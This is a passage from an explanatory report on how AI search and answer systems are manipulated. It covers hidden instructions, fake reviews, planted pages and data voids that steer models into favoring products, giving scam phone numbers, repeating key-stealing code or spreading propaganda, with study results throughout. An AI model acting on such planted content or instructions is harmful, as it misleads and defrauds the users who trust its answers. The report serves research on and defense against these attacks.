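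The makers might keep a truce if they compete month after month and each expects the other to retaliate forever after a first attack. In Hu's model, this works if they value next month's profit at no less than a certain fraction of the same profit today:

(0.85 − 0.50) ÷ (0.85 − 0.29) = 0.625.

The top line is what a maker gains by breaking the truce, and the bottom line is how much worse off it is when the other retaliates than in the month of its own attack. A business that plans ahead would easily pass this threshold. But the calculation assumes that each maker can see whether the other has attacked. A maker sees only rankings, citations and visits to its website, which also change for reasons other than an attack. Hu accepts that this would make a truce harder to keep.

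In this model, a partial defense can also make a truce slightly harder to sustain. If an AI company reduces the success rate of attacks from 80% to 60%, the payoff when both makers attack rises from 0.29 to 0.36, because both attacks succeed less often and do less damage to the market. Retaliation then hurts less, and the threshold for a truce rises from 0.625 to about 0.64. A much stronger defense solves the problem in this example, because at success rates below 10% an attack costs more than its expected gain, even against a competitor that refrains. Hu shows that weak attacks can remain profitable if they are very cheap, and the costs in practice may be low. Pfrommer and colleagues paid roughly $15 to $450 to run the models in their experiments, depending on the provider.

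### Hidden text in ChatGPT search

In December 2024, the Guardian tested OpenAI's recently launched ChatGPT search. Its journalists made a website that looked like a page of product reviews and asked ChatGPT about a camera reviewed there, according to heise online's *Hidden hints on websites can poison ChatGPT Search*. When the page also contained a hidden instruction to assess the camera favorably, ChatGPT did so despite the page's negative reviews. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Search Manipulated With Hidden Instructions* reported that hidden text could change the answer even when it contained no instruction.

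OpenAI did not comment on the specific case but said it had measures in place, according to Digital Watch's *ChatGPT search found vulnerable to manipulation*. Digital Watch also called the Guardian's test the first proof of such manipulation on a live AI search tool, although Nestaas and colleagues had published their tests of Bing and Perplexity six months earlier. The Guardian's test extended the finding to a third company and brought it to a much wider public. It showed that the manipulation was possible but not how often it would work. The journalists asked about a page they had built, so they did not learn whether ChatGPT would have chosen that page from the results of a general search for cameras.

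### From instructions to reviews

By 2026, hidden instructions had little effect on most current models, and researchers were paying more attention to text that resembles ordinary content. *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method called CORE and tests it on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 and Grok-3. The test collection covers 15 product categories with 200 products each, and includes the top ten Amazon search results for every product. The attacker could add text to one listing and see the model's answers, but not its internal workings.

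The researchers always promoted the last of the ten products. Without added text, that product never reached the top five of the models' recommendations, because the models largely kept Amazon's order. With the most effective kind of text, it reached the top five in 91.4% of trials, the top three in 86.6% and first place in 80.3%. In these simulated tests, the researchers gave the saved listings to the models directly.

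CORE produced three kinds of text: strings of characters with no clear meaning, arguments for ranking the product highly, and imitation customer reviews. The arguments and reviews were much more effective than the strings. They were also harder to detect with a common filter that measures perplexity, or how unpredictable a text is to a language model. Ordinary listings scored about 30, the reviews scored close to that, and the strings scored between 1,000 and 2,000. A shop that blocked gibberish would therefore stop text like Kumar and Lakkaraju's but let the invented reviews through. Invented reviews are also closer to the promotional content that sellers already pay others to write.

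These success rates apply to an attacker who can make repeated attempts, since the software could try a text on the model under test, check the resulting ranking and revise the text until it worked. A seller can do something similar with a public chatbot, but the chatbot's sources may change between attempts.

Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026), in *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, used a similar process on recommendations of real businesses, such as hotels and restaurants. They had two Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, search the live web, and saved the pages the models found. They then edited the saved copy of one page that already mentioned the business they wanted to promote, and gave the models the same set of pages in the same order. Any consistent change in the ranking would therefore come from the edit and not from a different search.

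The researchers compared 23 ways of editing a page to bring the business to first place. Each trial used one of these and allowed up to 20 attempts, and 62 of 124 trials succeeded. Some of these successes could have been luck, since a trial stopped as soon as the business came first. When the researchers gave the successful pages to the models again in new sessions, the business came first in 80.5% of cases on average. The trials covered only eight combinations of question and model, so the success rate could be quite different for other questions.

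Plain claims that a business ranked first, and ready-made lists with the business at the top, generally worked better than instructions, though how much better varied between the two models. In 2024, however, Nestaas and colleagues found that explicit instructions worked best on Bing, although praise addressed to the model was sometimes enough. The results are only loosely comparable because the studies used different models and questions.

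### The assumption that the model has the page

Most of these experiments skip the difficult step of getting the search engine to return the page. Kumar and Lakkaraju, Pfrommer and colleagues, and Jin and colleagues all gave the model the manipulated text or a link to it. Their success rates, like those of Chen and colleagues, apply only when the model sees the text, so they may overstate the danger in ordinary use.

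Nestaas and colleagues treat getting into the search results as a separate problem, which sellers can already address with ordinary SEO. Pfrommer and colleagues assume that the page already appears for the relevant questions and that the planted text is too small a change to affect whether it does. They offer preliminary evidence that adding the text hardly changes the retriever's numerical representation of the page. This argument is convincing for an established manufacturer whose page the system already reads, or for a seller whose product is already in Amazon's top ten, but weaker for an unknown seller with a new website.

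There is also an ethical reason for the assumption. To test the whole process on the open web, researchers would have to push fake products into the results that real shoppers see. Nestaas and colleagues named their own website in their questions partly to avoid this.

They also measured how far down the rankings Bing Copilot read. They asked it about popular news stories, people, films, recipes and stadiums, and checked the Bing rank of every page it used. In half of the searches, Copilot read at least one page ranked below tenth, which a person would not have seen on the first page of results. A manipulated page therefore does not need a top position to reach the model. Rank still mattered, because the order in which Copilot read pages closely followed Bing's ranking. The questions did not cover products, for which sellers compete harder.

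Caville and colleagues leave open whether their edits would still work with live retrieval. They cite recent work in which attacks succeeded when the text was given directly to a model, but failed to reach the model when the system first searched for pages and reranked them.

*Characterizing Adversarial GEO via Implicit Brand Injection* (Kriplani and Wang, 2026) included retrieval in its experiment, which used 60 invented brands and 1,000 informational articles on 12 subjects. In each test, software rewrote one sentence of an article to mention a brand once, in neutral terms, with no link or instruction. The test questions never named the brand, and whoever altered the article did not know them in advance. A retriever then searched all 1,000 articles for relevant passages, and one of five models, including GPT-5-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, wrote an answer from them.

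Under the most favorable conditions, the passage with the brand was among the top ten results for 82.2% of questions. The answer named the brand in up to 75.9% of cases where the passage reached the model, and in up to 62.7% of all cases. These two rates count any answer that named the brand, whether or not it endorsed it. The figures agree well with the formula for mention, since 0.822 × 0.759 is about 0.62.

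The highest retrieval rate comes from questions that a model wrote from the original article, so they match that article well. The retriever also searched a collection of only 1,000 articles, while on the open web the same article would compete with far more pages on its subject.

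## Scams, malicious links and dangerous advice in AI answers

In most of the experiments on product recommendations, the worst risk was a poor purchase. But AI answers can also direct people to fake login pages, scammers' phone numbers or dangerous treatments. Since 2025, researchers have measured how often AI search systems repeat this kind of content, and journalists have reported cases of people losing money.

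### Malicious sites behind harmless questions

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Unsafe LLM-Based Search*, tested seven public systems: ChatGPT search, Perplexity, Copilot, Grok, TextCortex and the Chinese assistants Doubao and Kimi. Their main test used real malicious sites. They started with about 24,000 addresses from three databases of dangerous websites, filtered out dead pages, shortened URLs and hacked pages on legitimate sites, and checked the rest by hand. They then drew 100 at random from the 325 sites that remained. The sites covered everyday subjects such as popular software, streaming services and cryptocurrency platforms.

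GPT-4o picked five keywords from the title and headings of each site, then turned them into a question that someone might type. For example, it turned keywords about MetaMask, a cryptocurrency wallet, into a question about how to use it. The researchers entered the keyword lists and the questions into all seven systems and classified the links in each response. They counted a site as malicious if it was involved in phishing (collecting passwords or payment details under a false name), malware, scams, spam or other illegal content.

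Across the seven systems, 47% of responses contained a malicious link. In 34%, the link was in the answer itself. In the others, it appeared only in the longer list of sources, which users usually have to open.

These rates do not describe ordinary use, because the questions came from the text of the malicious sites, which made those sites unusually likely to appear in the results. The rates apply to subjects on which scammers are already competing for attention, such as cryptocurrency wallets.

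The systems differed in how they handled the malicious pages they found. With the keyword lists, Grok cited a malicious link without any warning in 41 of 100 answers, TextCortex in 34 and Kimi in 32. ChatGPT search found more malicious links than most, an average of 3.04 per search, but cited only 13.2% of them. Perplexity cited 70.7% of the ones it found. Doubao cited almost as large a share, but attached a warning to most of the links it cited. Most systems gave safer results with full questions than with keywords. For example, the number of ChatGPT responses without any malicious link rose from 39 to 60. Doubao and Kimi did worse with full questions, which got past their refusals to discuss subjects such as gambling.

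Luo and colleagues also compared the AI systems with Google and Bing on 40 new searches. Both search engines returned malicious links for more of these searches than any AI system did, even with their safe-search filters on. But the researchers had already reported the malicious sites to the AI companies, which had started to deal with the problem. In their conference slides, the researchers describe the AI systems as safer than ordinary search after that contact. The search engines also had more chances to include a malicious link, because they returned about 18 links per results page, compared with about five per AI answer. The researchers checked 1,453 links from the two search engines and 1,422 from the seven AI systems.

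Two smaller tests used sites that the researchers built. In one, they published documentation for an invented cryptocurrency platform, with sample code that would have sent a user's private key to the site's operator. They then asked Perplexity about the platform using eight models, and all eight repeated the code without a warning and explained where to insert the key. According to the slides, the test still worked later with OpenAI's o3-mini. The platform existed only on the researchers' site, so no honest page could contradict the documentation. An attack on a well-known platform would face more competition from genuine pages. In the other test, Perplexity's models accepted an imitation site as the official one.

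### One unreliable page among real results

Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSearch*, wrote harmful pages but kept them off the public web. A model wrote their 300 test cases, 60 for each of five risks: advertising, bias, harmful output, prompt injection and misinformation. Each case contains a harmless question, a bad outcome, guidelines for a web page that might cause that outcome and a checklist for judging the answer.

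In a hypothetical advertising case, a user asks which weedkiller is safe around dogs, and the bad outcome is an answer that recommends a particular brand regardless of its quality. A second model follows the guidelines to write a page that favors the brand. After the AI search system answers, the second model uses the checklist to decide whether the answer recommended the brand.

In each test, the software runs a real Google search, takes the top five results and adds the unreliable page at the end. If the system searches again, the later results contain only real pages, so it has a chance to discover the problem. Every system sees a page written to the same guidelines, which do not ask for persuasive writing.

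The researchers tested 17 models in up to three setups. In the simplest, the software searches for the user's exact question and gives the results to the model. In the second, the model decides what to search for and can search up to three times. The third is a basic deep-research agent. The attack success rate is the share of runs in which the answer produced the bad outcome.

| Model | One fixed search | Model chooses its searches | Deep-research agent |
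|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 90.5% | 77.8% | 57.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.5% | 70.8% | 45.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.8% | 64.8% | 30.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.8% | 4.6% | not tested |
| GPT-5-mini | 18.9% | 4.9% | 16.1% |
| GPT-5 | 18.4% | 5.0% | not tested |

When the researchers left out the unreliable page, only 0.81% of answers on average counted as failures, so the page caused nearly all of the failures.

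However, the researchers' selection of cases probably raised the rates. They kept a case only if the page misled Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and the model answered safely without it. For prompt injection, only 60 of 883 drafts passed. The tests also ensure that the systems see the misleading page, so Dong and colleagues say their results measure how susceptible the systems are, not how often they fail in use. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

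Misinformation was the hardest risk to resist. With one fixed search, GPT-5 failed in 35.6% of misinformation cases and 5.0% of prompt injection cases. Chen and colleagues likewise found that planted factual claims worked better than planted instructions.

GPT-4.1-mini failed less often when it ran more searches. When searching was optional, it failed in about 74% of cases, whether it was allowed three searches or nine. When it had to use all its searches, the rate fell to 49.9% with three and 36.7% with nine. The extra searches returned only real pages, which gave the model more evidence against the bad one. An attacker with many pages in the results could reduce that benefit.

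Dong and colleagues also tried two simple defenses. Adding a warning about unreliable websites to the model's instructions had little effect. Having GPT-4.1-mini inspect the results first and remove suspicious pages cut the attack success rate by about half, although it caught only 44.2% of the unreliable pages. GPT-4.1-mini had the highest failure rate of all the models when answering questions, even though it could recognize many unreliable pages when that was its only task.

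The researchers examined summaries of GPT-5-mini's reasoning to find out why it did so much better. Attacks succeeded in 15% of runs where the summary included a discussion of source credibility and in 35% of the others. But attacks succeeded slightly more often when the summary contained an explicit warning against the unreliable page (19%) than when it didn't (14%). The researchers had no access to the full reasoning and did not settle on an explanation.

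### Fraudulent customer-service numbers

In cases reported outside the laboratory, the harmful content is often a phone number. In 2025, the Las Vegas businessman Alex Rivlin searched Google for the cruise company Royal Caribbean's customer-service number and called the one highlighted in the AI Overview. The person who answered knew the company's shuttle prices and pickup points in Venice, and Rivlin gave his credit card details for a payment of $768. The next day he saw two fraudulent charges, canceled the card and had the charges reversed, according to The Washington Post's *Google's AI pointed him to a customer service number* (2025). The newspaper's columnist found that Google and ChatGPT also presented the number as belonging to other cruise lines.

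Even before AI search, swindlers posted their own phone numbers on review sites and message boards as if they belonged to a company. If a number appears often enough, a search engine may show it to people looking for that company. According to the Post, swindlers in Rivlin's case manipulated ordinary search, and AI answers then repeated the false information. The newspaper did not identify the swindlers, so they may also have been targeting AI answers. Google told the Post that it had acted on several of the false numbers and was working on broader improvements for such "rarer queries". OpenAI said that many of the pages behind ChatGPT's answer seemed to be gone, and that its information could take time to update.

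Other cases rest on posts by individual users. Android Authority relays a Reddit post in which someone asked Google how to correct a misspelled name on a Southwest Airlines booking, and the AI Overview gave a scam phone number. In India, a customer of the delivery service Swiggy Instamart called a number from an AI Overview, and the supposed support agent asked the customer to share their screen and accept a payment request, according to Android Central's *Google's AI Overviews led users astray*. The service has no telephone support, so there was no genuine number to find. Neither account shows whether the scammers were targeting ordinary search or AI answers.

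By September 2026, three Israeli security researchers had reported a campaign in which swindlers used GEO techniques to place false phone numbers in answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI search, according to Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026). Their detection system had found attacks on 374 brands, including airlines, travel platforms and banks. Callers reached a professional-sounding call center that offered to handle legitimate requests for far more than the official price. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские эксперты* (2026) adds that the campaign also placed false email addresses and links in AI answers.

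These findings come from the researchers who built the detection system. It found attacks for 374 brands, but that number does not measure how many users saw a false answer or paid. A month later, *Travel scammers are tricking Google's AI bots with fake search results* (Couch-Friedman, 2026) also reported that travelers were losing thousands of dollars through fake call-center numbers displayed by Google.

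When the Israeli researchers reported the campaign, Google classified misleading AI answers as outside the scope of its program that rewards people for finding security flaws. This does not mean that Google leaves known scam numbers in place. OpenAI closed the report because the findings were "not reproducible", since answers vary from one query to the next. However, a scam can still reach many people if the false number appears in only some answers. If 10,000 people ask for an airline's number and 5% of the answers contain the false one, 500 people see it.

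### False addresses and false identities

In November 2024, a developer lost about $2,500 after asking ChatGPT for code to work with Solana, a cryptocurrency network. The code contained the web address of a fake Solana service, which collected the developer's private key, and thieves took the money within 30 minutes. Luo and colleagues and Dong and colleagues both cite the case from a social media thread, and Dong and colleagues trace the code to an unreliable GitHub page that the search had returned. Someone clearly built the fake service to steal, but neither paper establishes whether its builder was targeting AI systems or any programmer who might copy the code. Luo and colleagues' own test with invented documentation shows that the same approach can work when someone deliberately targets an AI system.

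In another case, AI answers supported a false identity. The FBI alleges that an Oregon man and a partner took about $1.3 million from at least 26 women, in part by posing as a San Francisco 49ers football player and his financial adviser. Some of the women became suspicious and looked him up. His false social media profiles sometimes led search engines and AI to confirm that he played for the team, according to a court document quoted in *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Dupré, 2026). He also posted screenshots of a Google AI Overview that described him as a 49ers receiver.

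The reported evidence does not establish an attack on Google's system, although the word "poisoned" in that headline suggests one. According to Fortune (2026), the alleged scheme began in February 2022, more than two years before Google introduced AI Overviews, and the profiles were meant to convince the women. Google's error therefore appears to have been accidental at first, although the man then allegedly used it to support his story. The $1.3 million is the alleged total for the whole fraud, and nobody has separated out how much of it depended on an AI answer.

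### Health advice

Search can make AI health answers more dangerous even without an attack. Dong and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B 1,000 yes-or-no health questions with and without Google search, and search changed 46 of the answers. The researchers read these answers and found that most of the changes made the model more accepting of risky treatments, often because it had retrieved unreliable pages such as anecdotal blogs.

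A blogger's sincere story about a cure is an error rather than manipulation, though some of these pages may have been selling something. The researchers counted changed answers rather than wrong ones, so the 46 cases don't give an error rate. GPT-5-mini wrote the questions, and Qwen3-8B is small enough to run on an ordinary computer, so a leading commercial system could behave quite differently.

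Poor sources are common enough to end up in many AI answers by chance. In a separate sample of 8,933 top-ten Google results for everyday questions, GPT-4.1 classified 4.3% as probable content farms, sites that publish shallow articles to attract search traffic. If such pages appeared independently, about 36% of searches would have at least one in the top ten. They probably cluster around certain subjects, which would lower that share but put several poor pages in the results for some questions.

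Researchers have used a made-up supplement to test deliberate manipulation of health answers. Paid networks have promoted health and finance products in articles written for AI assistants.

### Whether users check the answer

All these harms depend on what people do after reading an answer. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) ran two online experiments in which people completed tasks with either ordinary search or a search tool based on a language model. People using the language-model tool finished faster and made fewer but more complex queries. The researchers also looked for ways to reduce overreliance on the tool's wrong answers. Making fewer queries gives people fewer chances to come across a page that contradicts the answer.

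Globes reports that 92% of users accept AI answers as fact without checking them, but it attributes the figure only to unnamed "studies". The figure is also hard to reconcile with the 2025 Morning Consult survey, in which many people said they read the AI summary and also scroll down to the ordinary results. However, people may not do what they tell a survey, and neither finding shows how often they open a cited page.

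A wrong answer may not look suspicious either. In the SafeSearch tests, a model rated how helpful each answer would seem to a user. When the tested models chose their own searches, answers averaged 92.2 out of 100 with the unreliable page among the results and 91.4 without it. The page did not lower the average rating, though real users might have judged the answers differently.

Checking the cited page helps when the model has misread an accurate page, but much less against a planted phone number, because the page contains the same false number as the answer. According to Globes, the swindlers in the 2026 campaign posted on government and university websites, which a careful reader would be inclined to trust. A safer check is to look for the number on the company's own website. Before his search, Rivlin had looked for a number in Royal Caribbean's app but could not find one.

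AI systems can also fail to warn users who ask about a suspicious link. Luo and colleagues gave the seven systems web addresses from their earlier responses. Grok had previously listed 49 malicious addresses only among its sources. When the researchers submitted these directly, 48 appeared in the answer itself, some with a warning and some without. Much of this shift was predictable, because an answer about a web address will naturally mention it. The danger is the missing warnings, and the researchers found that most systems simply summarized the page. In their survey of 120 people, about a fifth said they put web addresses into AI search systems, all of them to get summaries.

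### Victims and losses

No one knows how many people have lost money through manipulated AI answers. The FBI included AI scams in its annual crime report for the first time in 2025, with 22,364 complaints and losses of roughly $893 million, according to Kent State University's *Artificial Intelligence Scams*. These figures cover every kind of fraud involving AI, including deepfakes (fabricated video or audio of real people), with no separate count for AI search. The average loss was about $40,000 per complaint, far more than Rivlin's $768 payment or the developer's $2,500, so much of the money was probably lost to other kinds of fraud.

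Complaints would also miss many victims of false phone numbers. Someone who calls a number from an AI answer may later remember only that they "googled" it. In the campaign Globes describes, a customer who paid an inflated fee to change a flight might get the new ticket and never realize that the call center was not the airline's.

Estimating the total loss would require knowing how often AI answers display false phone numbers, how many people call them, how many callers pay and how much they lose. Google told the Post that such queries were rare but gave no figures. Even a complete count would include people who would have found the same number in ordinary search results. To measure the added harm from AI answers, researchers would have to compare people who saw the AI answer with similar people who saw only the list of links.

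## Invented facts and propaganda on questions with few sources

Swiggy Instamart had no support line, so when a customer searched Google for its number, only a scammer had a reason to publish one. When a false page has few or no other pages to compete with, an AI search system may base its whole answer on it. Propagandists can also exploit such gaps, and researchers have measured how easily invented facts enter AI answers this way.

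### Data voids

Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft coined the term "data void" in May 2018 for search queries that return few or no useful results, often because people rarely search for them. The first version of the report *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) contrasts "basketball" with "underwater basket weaving". Far more people search for basketball, and far more pages discuss it. A new page about basketball starts at the bottom of a very long list, while one about underwater basket weaving may go straight to the top.

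The fuller version of the report, by Golebiewski and boyd (2019), describes how manipulators exploit these gaps. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, summarize the five kinds of void it identifies:

- Breaking news: people search for an event before reliable reports exist, as after the 2017 shooting in Sutherland Springs, when false claims blaming left-wing groups appeared before official information.
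- Strategic new terms: manipulators coin a phrase, fill the web with pages about it and encourage people to look it up, as they did with "crisis actors" after mass shootings.
- Outdated terms: reputable writers have dropped a term that people still search for, so most of the new pages about it come from others.
- Fragmented concepts: different words for one subject lead to different sets of pages, as "Vatican sexual abuse" and "Vatican pedophiles" did in 2018.
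- Problematic queries: the question contains a disturbing or false premise that reputable sources seldom address directly, such as "did the Holocaust happen?"

A data void can arise without any manipulation. Companies often look for a unique search term for a new brand, as boyd notes in Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids*, so a legitimate weedkiller with an invented name also has only its maker's page at first. The two researchers were struck that some people were building many pages around a new term to draw readers deeper into a subject, without promoting any single website.

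When few sources cover a question, an ordinary results page often looks odd, with personal blogs and fringe forums where readers would expect newspapers or official sites. An AI search system turns the same pages into fluent paragraphs, and an answer drawn from one page can read much like an answer drawn from twenty. Guerra and colleagues argue that this makes data voids more dangerous in AI search than in ordinary search, but they did not test the argument on users. An attentive reader may still notice that every citation links to the same site.

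### The dispute over the Pravda network

In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published an audit of ten chatbots and concluded that Russian propagandists were deliberately feeding them false stories. The stories came from the Pravda network, a Moscow-based group of websites. According to NewsGuard, the network had 150 domains and targeted 49 countries in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project estimated that the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, as reported in Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

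NewsGuard believes these articles are meant for chatbots more than for people. The technology site The Decoder cites an estimate that one of the network's sites has fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, which fits that theory. But low traffic could also mean the propagandists failed to attract the human readers they wanted.

For the audit, NewsGuard asked the chatbots about 15 false stories that the network had spread between April 2022 and February 2025. The chatbots repeated the false claim in 33.5% of their answers, debunked it in 48.2% and gave no clear verdict in 18.2%. NewsGuard saw this as evidence of "LLM grooming", which means flooding the web with text so that developers include it in training data (data poisoning) or search engines return it to chatbots (evidence manipulation).

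Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues tested this explanation in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). On 22 April 2025, they put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. Five questions came from NewsGuard's report. Another five closely matched very specific claims on Pravda sites, such as stories about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. The last three concerned broad claims that reputable media had already debunked. They ran four copies of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern, which gave 416 answers.

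| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the questions | 15 false stories from the Pravda network | 13 claims: ten narrow, three widely debunked |
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Answers that repeated or supported the false claim | 33.5% | 5% |

Only 34 of the 416 answers (8%) linked to a Pravda site, nearly all of them from Copilot, and only four used the link to support a false claim. Most of the others cautioned that the claim was unverified or connected it with known disinformation outlets. However, about a third presented the Pravda site as one side of conflicting reports, which gives a propaganda outlet more credit than it deserves.

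Question choice alone can't explain the gap between 33.5% and 5%, because ten of the 13 questions in the second study were also narrow, and five were NewsGuard's own. The selection of chatbots may explain part of it, since the second study covered only four of NewsGuard's ten. If those four had also repeated false claims in 5% of their answers in NewsGuard's test, the other six would have had to average about 52% for the overall rate to reach 33.5%, assuming an equal number of answers from each. The second study was also done after NewsGuard's report had attracted attention, which gave the companies time to react and journalists time to publish corrections.

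The two groups may also have counted differently. Alyukov and colleagues object that NewsGuard did not publish its full set of questions or its rules for classifying answers, and that it used obscure questions designed to get past safety filters. They also say it mixed up claims the chatbots repeated with claims the chatbots flagged as false. NewsGuard did have a separate category for debunked claims, but without its rules, outsiders can't check how it sorted the doubtful cases. NewsGuard also had a commercial interest in the subject, because alongside the audit it launched a service to protect AI models from foreign propaganda.

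The smaller study's 416 answers come from only 13 questions, with 32 answers per question, so replacing one or two questions could change the rates considerably. All the questions were in English. The researchers describe the work as a preliminary audit.

The dispute is also about why the chatbots cited Pravda. Alyukov and colleagues reasoned that successful grooming would put Pravda links in answers to all kinds of questions. But 14 of the 34 links appeared in answers to NewsGuard's questions, 20 in answers to the very specific ones, and none in answers to questions about widely debunked claims. The researchers conclude that the chatbots cited Pravda because of data voids, where better sources were missing.

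The pattern is good evidence of when Pravda pages reach an answer but much weaker evidence of why the pages exist, because a network that deliberately published millions of articles for chatbots would also succeed mainly on subjects nobody else had written about. Alyukov and colleagues accept that manipulators can create data voids artificially. According to an article on the security site Lawfare, both explanations are partly true, because some chatbot errors result from stories that had spread widely across the web and others from direct attempts to corrupt the systems.

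NewsGuard's evidence of intent includes a January 2025 talk in Moscow in which John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive turned propagandist, discussed pushing Russian narratives. Such statements are better evidence of ambition than of effect, and Alyukov and colleagues note that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets. Neither audit shows that the network changed what any model learned in training. A link to a Pravda page suggests that the model found the claim through search, but a false claim without a link could have come from search or training.

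A quick test published in November 2025 by UTS (2025), the University of Technology Sydney, found even less. The chatbots' sources included Meduza and The Kyiv Independent but no Pravda sites. ChatGPT and Copilot dismissed two of NewsGuard's stories as false and linked to fact-checkers. The author calls the test anecdotal, and at least one of the two stories was a poor test of whether chatbots cite Pravda. *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (2025), an appendix to the earlier study, shows that asking whether Ukraine's president had banned the social network Truth Social produced no Pravda links in April either. Fact-checkers had probably already published enough about that claim to fill the gap in sources.

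### The BBC's hot dog test

In February 2026, the BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain tested how little effort it takes to influence AI answers to a question with few sources. He published a page on his personal website called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" and ranked himself first. This took about 20 minutes, according to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*.

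Within 24 hours, Google's Gemini app and AI Overviews repeated the claim, as did ChatGPT. Anthropic's Claude did not, according to Search Engine Journal's *The AI Slop Loop*. The SEO consultant Lily Ray, who wrote the article, had found in a similar test that AI answers were easy to influence, but wondered whether her own site's good reputation had helped. Germain's site normally got very little search traffic, so a well-known site was evidently not necessary.

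An AI answer that repeats the ranking can easily hide the fact that the winner wrote it, even if the answer includes a link. The page also had no competition. Gizmodo points out that Google's data show practically no searches for the topic, and Ray notes that very few users would ever ask about it. The test therefore shows that these systems will base an answer on one self-published page when they have no other source. It did not test whether the same page could have displaced a real champion, and one joke page is too small a sample to rank Claude above the others.

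Germain worried that the same method would work for serious subjects. *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the BBC found similar tactics around medical supplements and retirement finances. Google changed its spam policies in May, after the BBC's reporting.

### Fifty-six invented topics

Guerra and colleagues turned this kind of test into a controlled experiment. They drafted 90 false claims and terms from business, health, law, politics and technology, and kept 56 after checking that each was harmless and clearly belonged to one of the five kinds of void. One claim was that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were always red. Before publishing anything, they also asked ChatGPT about the topics, and in most cases they accepted a topic only if ChatGPT searched the web and reported finding little or nothing.

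They then had ChatGPT write a page of 700 to 1,000 words on each topic, with invented names and details that would show whether an answer had drawn on the page. Twenty-five days after publishing the pages, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about every topic in neutral, excited and skeptical tones, and collected 504 answers.

Something from the planted page appeared in 156 answers, or 31.0%. The researchers count each of these as a success for the attacker, including those that only list a link to the page or that cite it with a warning.

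| What the answer did | Answers | Share of all 504 |
|---|---|---|
| Cited or used the content without a warning | 109 | 21.6% |
| Cited or used the content with a warning | 40 | 7.9% |
| Only listed a link | 7 | 1.4% |
| Contained no trace of the page | 348 | 69.0% |

Only 40 of the 149 answers that cited or used the false content (26.8%) expressed any doubt about it, although the claim's only source was a single unknown page. About one in five of all answers cited or used the content without a warning, and even those did not necessarily endorse the claim.

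The site that hosted the page mattered most. The researchers published 20 pages on a site more than six years old, and Google indexed them automatically. They put another 36 on new sites, submitting 21 to Google by hand and leaving 15 for search engines to discover.

| Hosting site | Gemini | ChatGPT | Sonar Pro | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established | 78% | 38% | 52% | 56% |
| New, submitted to Google | 14% | 43% | 30% | 29% |
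| New, not submitted | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The pages in the last group failed in all 135 answers, most likely because the systems never found them. Without that group, the success rate rises from 31.0% to 42.3%. The higher figure better reflects what happens once a page is in a search index, since the lower one depends on how many undiscoverable pages the researchers chose to include.

Guerra and colleagues found similar average success rates across systems, 33% for Gemini and 30% for each of the others, and no evidence that a user could gain much protection by choosing a different system. But Gemini relied heavily on the established site and seldom used the new ones, while ChatGPT treated the two groups about equally. A manipulator with only a new website would therefore have had much less success with Gemini than with ChatGPT. The researchers' statistical model could not detect this difference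 because it estimated the effects of system and site separately.

The skeptical tone also drew more warnings. Planted content appeared in 28% of answers to skeptical questions and 31% of answers to neutral ones, a difference small enough to be chance. But among answers that cited or used the content, 18 of 44 included a warning when the question was skeptical, compared with 8 of 50 when it was neutral. Overall, 15% of skeptical questions and 25% of neutral ones led to planted content without a warning. When the researchers added more of the page's vocabulary to neutral questions, the share of answers with planted content rose from 31% to 39%.

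Among the five kinds of void, planting content worked best for breaking news and worst for problematic queries. It appeared in 44 of 90 answers across the ten breaking-news topics. The researchers suggest that search systems favor recent pages, and that a question that assumes a conspiracy may make the model more cautious. The news events were mostly trade fairs and conferences, and the researchers collected the answers weeks after publishing the pages. Results may therefore differ in the first hours after a shooting or an accident, when people search most urgently and facts change quickly.

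Results could also differ between topics of the same kind. Two pages on the established site each gave a familiar concept an unfamiliar name. The page about plea bargaining succeeded in five of nine answers, while the page about health-data rules succeeded in only one. Differences between topics accounted for nearly 37% of the variation that the other factors left unexplained.

How the page was written mattered much less. Guerra and colleagues had first examined which pages ChatGPT retrieved and cited for a set of difficult research questions. Pages with accurate technical terms, statistics and references did better, while pages with fluent prose did worse. They gave the favored features to 46 of the 56 planted pages and removed them from the other ten, but detected no difference in success. With only ten pages in one group, they could have missed a modest effect, though they could rule out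 a doubling of the odds. One would expect this result when a question has few sources. Aggarwal and colleagues measured how a page gains words in an answer at its competitors' expense, and the planted pages had almost no competitors.

All these rates also assume that the user asks about the planted subject. The researchers give the example of a made-up supplement called Ulvexa. A parent who has read about Ulvexa in a forum asks whether it is safe for children, and that question leads straight to the manipulator's page. The experiment did not include broader questions, such as which supplements are safe for children. The manipulator must therefore first persuade people to ask about the planted subject. If 10,000 people read the forum post and 1% of them ask an AI search system about Ulvexa, about 22 of those 100 people would read the claim without a warning, at the experiment's overall rate.

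In that respect, the test is far more favorable to the manipulator than a general product search. But it is also conservative, because each topic had only one page. Several pages on different sites could seem to confirm one another, a possibility that Guerra and colleagues leave for future work. They also did not compare their voids with subjects that have many good sources, so their figures can't show how much protection good sources provide. The closest comparison is a topic tied to the heavily covered Epstein case, where the planted content appeared in only one of nine answers.

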